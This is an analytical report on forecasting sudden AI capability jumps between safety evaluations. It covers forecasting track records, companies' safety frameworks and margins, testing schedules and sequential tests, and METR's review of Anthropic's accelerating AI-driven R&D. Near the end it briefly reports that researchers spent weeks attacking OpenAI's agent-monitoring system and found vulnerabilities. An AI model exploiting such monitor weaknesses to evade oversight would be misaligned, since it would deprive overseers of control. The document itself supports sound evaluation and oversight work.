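Tern's developer would have difficulty taking a probability directly from AI Impacts' study, because it isn't obvious that six months of AI development should count as either one data point or half a year of an ordinary technology.

| Way of counting | Chance of a large robust jump in six months |
|---|---|
| Half a year, at the average rate per year (0.1%) | 0.05% |
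| One data point, for the September test (1.4%) | 1.4% |
| One data point, in a trend that has had such a jump (4.9%) | 4.9% |
| 30 data points, one for each notable new model | 34% |

The highest figure is almost 700 times the lowest. The last row is certainly unreasonable, since it would mean a century's worth of progress at once roughly every 14 months, but nothing in the study rules out the calculation. A rate per year makes sense if jumps depend on the passage of time, rather than on the number of attempts, in which case a rate per data point makes sense. AI companies now make far more attempts per year than the shipbuilders and bridge engineers who supplied much of the data, so the rate per year is probably too low for them, though how much too low is a matter of judgement. When Sempere adjusted his own figures for AI, he guessed a 30% chance that it will ever have a large robust jump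 and 2% a year if so, but said he hadn't reached these numbers in a principled way.

Tests at one laboratory would take about 150 years to put the chance of a jump below 1% per half-year, but AI Impacts' records already cover centuries. They make a jump of a hundred years' progress look unlikely in any given half-year, assuming such jumps are as likely in AI models as in the technologies studied, such as ocean liners. But a gain of 20 percentage points on a set of break-in tasks might take only a year or two of ordinary progress. Smaller jumps are more common, as the study's 88 substantial ones show, and the study doesn't count jumps of only one or two years' progress, so its upper bound doesn't apply to them.

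Tern's score of zero is also a problem, because its predecessor scored zero too. The past yearly rate is therefore zero, and dividing by it makes any improvement an infinitely large jump. AI Impacts excludes first steps from zero because every measure that starts at zero has one, so AI Impacts' low base rate doesn't apply to Tern's first success. The group answers that an important new ability will usually also improve some broader measure on which there was earlier progress. For Tern, that measure could be the average number of steps it completes before it fails. If the predecessor averaged four steps out of 20 and Tern averages seven a year later, the past rate is three steps a year, and an average of 13 in September would be a jump of a year and a half.

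## How well forecasters anticipated sudden advances

AI Impacts' base rates don't include any knowledge specific to AI. Tern's developer could instead ask forecasters who follow the field for the chance of a 20-point gain by September. Researchers have collected similar forecasts since 2021, and we can now compare many of them with the results.

A forecast of progress can be too low in two ways. The forecaster may underestimate the trend, so that results gradually rise above the forecast, or may judge the trend correctly but miss a jump, so that the forecast looks accurate until a single result exceeds it. Missing a jump is worse for a developer who relies on a test every six months, because the earlier scores give no sign that the forecast is wrong.

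### The MATH and MMLU contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

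| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (resistance to misleading images) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and the MATH and MMLU results both landed in the far tails.

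The forecasters' error on MATH came from missing a sudden jump. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened and stayed at about 7% until Google announced its Minerva model on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so Minerva passed that mark about three years early.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. But that limit doesn't explain the whole error. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, said the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no limit on the distribution. They gave only about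 a 25% chance that it would exceed 50.3% even by then.

Another commenter argued that the forecasters should have been less certain because few people had tried the benchmark and the first scores were very low. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This is one example chosen with hindsight, but the argument also applies to Tern, whose testers have tried one plain harness on a new set of tasks, so a low score there leaves a lot of room for quick gains.

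A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the next set of forecasts, including his own. The MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was at his 66th percentile. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, did slightly better than Steinhardt. The MATH result fell within the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

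The second MMLU error arose partly because forecasters underestimated existing methods. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, but Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give 74.2%. In the formula for Tern, the forecasters left out part of *g*, the gain available from known methods. This was separate from any error in *m*, the gain from new ones.

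Steinhardt made his MATH forecast partly by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and by his count the record rose by 18. He forgot that bigger models would also train on more data. He thinks about 8 points came from fine-tuning a model to write its solutions step by step, which its developers had meant only as a change of format. His total was fairly good even though some details were wrong.

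The contest's rules also excluded some gains that would matter to a developer. Soon after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets it run programs. This result didn't count because the contest allowed no calculators, a restriction that won't apply to Tern's users.

One experienced forecaster did not forecast on the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. A jump that surprises every outside forecaster may therefore already be known inside the company that made it. Tern's developer has this advance knowledge of its own unreleased methods, but not of what its competitors or users are building.

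### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a larger tournament, held in 2022, in which 169 people predicted events related to AI, pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. Some were experts in these fields, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

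| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

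The tournament's first round took place around July 2022, just as Minerva appeared. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55% in that round because they hadn't predicted Minerva's score. By the final round, in about October, everyone could see that score, and one participant cited the miss in Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters raised their forecasts but were still too low, so their remaining error was in forecasting the trend after the jump.

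Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, always predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, most of which weren't about AI benchmarks.

### Forecasts from before and after o3

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 in which 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 partway through, which made the survey a natural experiment on sudden advances. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

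| Benchmark | Score given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

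The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect because it combines two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median before o3 missed the jump and was about 30 percentage points too low, while the median afterwards overreacted slightly and was about 10 points too high. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that o3's reported score of 24% passed the first group's median for the end of 2025 a year early. Epoch AI measured o3 at 18.7% in its own tests, which doesn't change the conclusion.

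The Cybench error looks more like an underestimated trend, made worse by an incorrect starting score. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, without knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same 27-point gain, their median would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

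The respondents were mostly early-career AI professionals who already expected very fast progress, so their results are probably better than a typical forecaster's. However, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than the others.

### The 2025–26 panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 matched the median expert's 2030 forecast almost at once, scoring 33% on one set of problems. The panel disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least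 60% by 2030.

The jump was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. Someone who ran all four and could tell which answers were right would already have scored 20%. Five out of 15 is also compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, a range that includes 14%. The forecast was still wrong under the question's rules, which count the best score on any set. Experts who predict a record on such small sets need to allow for luck as well as progress.

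The panel's next forecast of this kind concerned METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of 3.1 hours.

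The experts' forecast seems to have been too low mainly because it followed a slow trend. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's older estimate. At the newer pace of doubling every four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. Whether Mythos Preview was also a jump depends on how long the previous record had stood, since a doubling takes only four months at that pace. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar error by one forecaster, whose mid-January prediction for METR's 50% horizon already seemed clearly too low by early March.

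In another case, the forecasters may have misjudged what existing models could do. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most predicted a date after 2030. By April 2025, the Institute and the testing group SecureBio had found that o3 could already match that team. Forecasters who don't know what current models can do will make mistakes that look like failures to predict sudden advances, and a good evaluation would prevent many of these mistakes.

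### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

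| Group | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Median of all forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

These results came from people doing practical work, while most of the underestimates concerned benchmarks. Ramez Naam draws a similar distinction for office work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Citing data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. If he is right, a developer could forecast Tern's benchmark score correctly and still misjudge what Tern can do to a real company network.

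Some people have forecast jumps that didn't come. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. No model did. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's creators, put actual progress on its numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At 65%, developments that the scenario fits into a year would take about 18 months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that both men moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025, then earlier in 2026.

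Underestimates have still been more common recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Knowing about unreleased models helps them forecast, but they also benefit when investors expect fast progress.

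### Calibration on rare events

These records are much better at showing errors in ordinary forecasts than in forecasts of rare jumps. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In AI Digest's survey, respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI found that between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result for each of the five benchmarks, with an average of 81%. This suggests excellent calibration, but the 684 ranges cover only five outcomes, so one surprising result could make more than a hundred of them fail together. For the revenue of AI companies, which was nearly double the median forecast, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

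Small probabilities are much harder to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that Tern will gain 20 points in six months, and the same chance for many similar models. If every question resolves "no", it takes 59 independent questions to reject a true rate of 5%, by the zero-failure formula. If one resolves "yes", rejecting that rate takes 93 questions.

A worse forecaster can come out ahead on the usual scores. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so lower is better. If the true rate is 5%, a forecaster who always says 5% should eventually beat one who always says 1%, but may trail until enough questions have resolved.

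| Outcome | Penalty for saying 1% | Penalty for saying 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Jump | 0.9801 | 0.9025 |

But after 20 questions there is a 36% chance that no jump has occurred, in which case the forecaster who said 1% is ahead. After 59 questions, there is about a 20% chance that at most one jump has occurred, and that forecaster is still ahead if so. This helps explain why the no-change rule did so well in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute says that many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

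Asking about many models and benchmarks at once would produce 59 questions quickly, but the answers would depend on the same advances. If the four AI results in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. More likely, language models improved faster than the superforecasters expected, and all four results followed from that. With a correlation of 0.3, the value used earlier for laboratories, 59 questions about the same half-year count as about 3.2 independent ones, and adding more questions would never bring this above about 3.3. Rejecting a rate of 5% would take about nine years of such surveys with no jumps.

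### Asking forecasters about Tern

Like Tern's testers, forecasters have no data on methods that don't exist yet. The tournament suggests that they would probably predict ordinary progress no better than someone who extends the trend. They can still help choose which trend to extend, and Steinhardt's list of possible improvements shows how they can go beyond extrapolation. A forecaster could estimate separately how much a debugger, a larger token budget and more reinforcement learning would each add to Tern's score, then allow for ideas that nobody has listed. The first two can be tested now, so measurements could replace that part of the forecast.

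Forecasters can also estimate what a test result would mean. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) described a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress under several hypothetical conditions. In the biosecurity study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists.

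That condition had already come true by April 2025. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed their 77 forecasters about a very similar risk, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The two groups were different people answering slightly different questions, so neither was necessarily inconsistent. But a developer shouldn't assume that experts who say a result would alarm them will be alarmed when it happens.

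Seeing a result changes forecasts. The clearest example in these records is the improvement in FrontierMath forecasts after o3's announcement, although the people who answered later weren't necessarily the same people. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the many people who came to expect faster progress after a METR report should have changed their minds sooner, because much of the evidence had been available for months.

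Parry and colleagues tested the effect more directly by showing forecasters the results of the laboratory trial and surveying 65 of them again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the middle half of the forecasts for the group with language models ranged only from 6% to 7.5%.

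Nobody has yet shown that the new forecasts are more accurate. The 5.2% success rate is four people out of 77, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 13%, even without accounting for newer models. The forecasters agree with one another much more closely than the trial alone justifies. They also know each other's answers, which could have made their forecasts converge whether or not those answers were right.

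The FrontierMath forecasters improved because they saw a score from after the jump. Tern's March score comes from before any jump its developer is worried about. Showing forecasters that score would correct mistakes about what Tern can do now, like the ones in the virology survey. But the people who predicted FrontierMath in early December 2024 also knew the score at the time, and it led them to expect too little progress.

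## How developers and regulators cover the time between evaluations

A developer that can't predict a jump in capability can still prepare for one by tightening security while a model is some distance below the dangerous level, so that a late gain doesn't immediately reach that level, and by testing again before much has changed. AI companies describe such precautions in published safety frameworks, and rules in the European Union and California now rely on these documents.

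### Anthropic's rules since 2023

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its change log goes back to September 2023, when the policy had a fixed safety margin and a fixed timetable.

| Version | Safety margin | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A sixfold buffer | Three months of post-training enhancements, among other triggers |
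| 2.0 (October 2024) | A case that the model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold | Four times the effective compute, or six months of post-training enhancements |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | None stated | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, or a significantly more capable model |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a developer can increase it by training for longer or more efficiently. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in 2024 because it considered the science of evaluations "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It instead asked testers to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change their results. Anthropic also extended the interval for post-training enhancements from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had led teams to run evaluations frequently instead of making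 them more thorough.

These explanations are reasonable, and the second matters for any developer choosing a schedule. But outsiders could check a model against a sixfold buffer, whereas they can use an informal estimate only if the company publishes one.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The mid-August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A capability gain on 16 July could therefore go unreported for up to seven months, if the next report does not appear until February 2027.

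Two rules can shorten that wait. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both rules depend on Anthropic noticing the change, and neither mentions a better harness for an already public model. None of the policy's four capability thresholds concerns computer break-ins, so Anthropic would have no threshold to compare with a score like Tern's.

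The 2026 rewrite also weakened Anthropic's commitments for when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay development only in particular situations, such as when it clearly leads the field, though it says it might pause in others.

### Other frameworks and the EU code

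Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also moved away from fixed testing intervals. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version omits both intervals but keeps the alert threshold, a score set low enough to warn that a model might reach the dangerous level before the next test. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, promised tests at every doubling of effective compute during training. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI omits that rule and treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users might achieve.

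Companies that sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to allow a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, though the code doesn't fix the size of the margin. They also agree to update their reports to the EU's AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models. The code also requires monitoring after release, which Goemans and colleagues describe as an emerging norm in a field that has mostly concentrated on what happens before release.

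*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is how a company factors post-training enhancements into its capability assessments. It belongs to the group on risk treatment, where the median company scored 21%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion in that group would have scored 54%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

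Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They add that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model hasn't changed. Their scores measure whether a company has written a commitment down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

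Vague commitments may also be safer for the companies. Under California's SB-53, a large developer may have to pay up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to stay "sufficiently far" from a threshold than a promise to keep a sixfold buffer.

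### A margin for Tern

Suppose Tern's developer wants a margin that covers the six months until September. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that a year of better methods is worth 6 times as much compute, so six months are worth about 2.4 times as much. At the top of their range, 50 times a year, six months are worth about 7 times as much.

The developer still has to turn those factors into a test score. One way is to assume that Tern's success rate follows the S-shaped curve from Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale. On that curve, an *F*-fold gain in compute multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a fixed amount:

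odds in September = odds in March × *F*^(*α* × *k*)

With the steepness *α* = 3 used in the earlier examples and their value of compute, *k* = 0.168, the exponent is about one half, so a fourfold gain in compute doubles the odds. The developer's 20% threshold corresponds to odds of 0.25. Dividing these odds by their expected growth gives the highest score, expressed as odds, that Tern could have in March without reaching the threshold by September.

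| Gain by September | Equivalent increase in compute | Highest safe score in March |
|---|---|---|
| Six months at 6 times a year | 2.4 | 14% |
| Six months at 50 times a year | 7 | 8.5% |
| A step like the arrival of reasoning models | 8 | 8% |
| One strong post-training enhancement | 30 | 4.3% |

The third row uses the 0.35-unit gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini. The last row uses the top of the typical range in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

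A model that scored 13% in March would be within the margin for the central trend. If somebody then found an enhancement equivalent to using 30 times the compute, its success rate would rise to about 45%. The margin covers the gain the developer expected, and a jump is by definition much larger.

The developer could choose a larger margin, but the record of ordinary progress doesn't show how large it should be. At 4.3%, the developer would have to apply strict security to many models that never became dangerous. Even that margin would miss a case like the Manufactoria puzzles, which a model learned to solve after starting from zero.

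Tern failed every task. Its true score could still be as high as 3%, which leaves room for a gain equivalent to about 63 times the compute. This margin depends on assumptions that the test can't check. If the tasks come in related families and the bound is 8.6%, the margin shrinks to about 7 times. If scores on break-in tasks rise twice as steeply as assumed, it shrinks from 63 times to 8. The calculation also starts from the score with the testers' plain harness and two million tokens, so the margin has to cover the elicitation gap as well as later progress.

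### How often to test

Testing more often shortens the time a jump goes unnoticed, but it doesn't make a jump less likely. If the hazard rate is 10% a year, the chance of at least one jump in a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, on any schedule. A jump is equally likely at any point between two tests, so with perfect tests it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. That is three months with tests every six months and about two weeks with monthly tests.

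Real tests also miss some jumps. If each test has an independent chance *d* of catching a jump that has already happened, and *h* is the time between tests, then

average time unnoticed = *h*/2 + *h* × (1 − *d*)/*d*

| Schedule | Chance that each test catches the jump | Average time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 100% | 3 months |
| Every six months | 80% | 4.5 months |
| Every month | 100% | 2 weeks |
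| Every month | 80% | 3 weeks |
| Every month | 12% | 8 months |

The last row uses the chance that ten runs of each model would reveal an improvement from 30% to 60%. A developer who tests monthly but limits each test to ten runs would, on average, notice a jump later than one who runs a good test twice a year. A monthly test must detect a jump at least 29% of the time to match or improve on the average delay of a perfect six-monthly test. This comparison supports Anthropic's decision to lengthen its interval, provided the extra time improved the evaluations.

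All of this assumes that a test can detect a jump that the previous month's test missed. If every test uses a harness that lacks the tool Tern needs, they will all miss the jump, and testing more often will only produce more scores of zero.

Tests after particular events may show more for the same effort than tests on fixed dates. A developer knows when it has changed Tern's post-training or started offering a larger token budget, and can test the new version before releasing it. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested within weeks of each other are a good reason to test every checkpoint before it goes into use. The developer won't always know when outsiders have built a better harness, so it still needs regular tests to catch those gains.

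While Tern runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor for outside users whose agents get further into networks than its own testers did. Goemans and colleagues recommend this, along with closer cooperation between developers, outside testers and governments to improve elicitation. But monitoring systems have weaknesses. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and an employee of Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

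### False alarms from repeated tests

A developer who tests often will also see more false alarms. If Tern never changes and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the tests, allowing each a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. This keeps the total below 5%, but it makes each test less sensitive, and the developer has to decide in advance how many tests to run.

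Sequential tests do not fix that number in advance. Suppose the testers want to know whether Tern's success rate has risen from 3% or less to 20%. They keep a running score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.20/0.03, or about 6.7, because a success is that much more likely at a 20% rate than at a 3% rate. Each failure multiplies it by 0.80/0.97, or about 0.82. They raise an alarm if the score reaches 20. Solving three of the first 16 tasks, for example, would be enough.

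If Tern's true rate is 3%, the score stays the same on average, since 0.03 × 6.67 + 0.97 × 0.825 = 1. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. The testers can therefore check the score after every task, for as many years as they like, and the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. Johari and colleagues use the same principle for website tests, but average over many possible sizes of improvement instead of choosing one.

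This version is slow to detect a late jump. After five months of failing 100 tasks a month, Tern's running score would be below 10⁻⁴¹. If Tern's success rate then rose to 20%, the score would take about 440 more tasks, or more than four months of testing, to reach 20.

Factories have long used a variant called CUSUM to detect changes. The testers reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a long run of failures doesn't count against a later success. A false alarm will eventually happen, but the testers choose how rare to make it. With an alarm level of 12,000, the average wait for a false alarm would be at least 12,000 tasks, or ten years at 100 tasks a month. A real jump to 20% would take about 50 tasks to detect, or half a month's testing.

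This works much better than repeating an ordinary test, but it requires new, unrelated tasks. Five successes in a row multiply the score by about 13,000, which is enough to set off the alarm. If Tern's tasks come in families of five that succeed or fail together, one lucky family could set it off. The testers would have to count each family as a single result, and they would need 1,200 families a year to keep the same speed.

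Sequential methods protect only against being misled by chance variation in the results. They can't detect an improvement in a model that testers haven't received.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside testers usually can't access unreleased models, but some companies have begun to let them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in a trial that began in February 2026, and also shared private information about the pace of progress.

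METR then studied one company, Anthropic, in more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

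METR's estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With every developer's models included, the ratio was 1.4. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

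Inside access raised METR's estimate. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only the public models could think there had been a single step up at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, which the internal models make harder to believe.

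A faster trend matters for Tern's developer because it uses up a safety margin sooner. In an example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double the pace. At the faster pace, it would grow ninefold in six months instead of threefold. The sixfold buffer that Anthropic dropped in 2024 would last almost ten months at the normal pace, but just under five at the faster one, which is too short to cover the six months between tests.

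METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If METR is right, tracking a company's compute purchases would not have revealed the acceleration.

### Disagreement about the threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the pace of progress. A model reaches it if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress", compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is responsible for much of the doubling, and that the trend points to still more acceleration. A rule like this can respond to changes between tests of particular skills. That is useful because, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, the models have reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's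 best task-based tests of AI research.

An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether a threshold of 2 has been reached. The threshold's wording adds to the difficulty because it can be read in more than one way. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The actual pace is about 1.7 times that, which on one reading falls short of the threshold. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the threshold seems to have been crossed already. Anthropic concedes in its change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

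The August Risk Report had a similar problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold.

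Readers of the public version couldn't have known how close the number was. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic decides that a model hasn't crossed that threshold, the policy doesn't require outsiders to check the decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Anthropic invited METR's review voluntarily.

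### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said METR's review was separate from this commitment but illustrated why such evaluators are useful, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could help with the part of Tern's formula that outside tests can't measure. To outsiders, an unpublished training method is part of *m*, like one that nobody has invented yet. An embedded evaluator can see that the method works and ask for a test before anyone applies it to Tern. They can also look at small experiments, failed attempts and planned training runs, which would help them estimate how often improvements occur and how large the successful ones are. METR had already asked for more evidence of this kind when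 it reviewed Anthropic's previous Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which change before capabilities do.

Employees' impressions are less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

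Inside access also has limits that more time wouldn't remove. An evaluator at one company can't see a rival's new method or a harness that criminals are building. The index METR used is an average, so it can miss a sharp gain in one dangerous skill. Even people with full access have to guess about methods that nobody has tried. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review and had little confidence in this conclusion.

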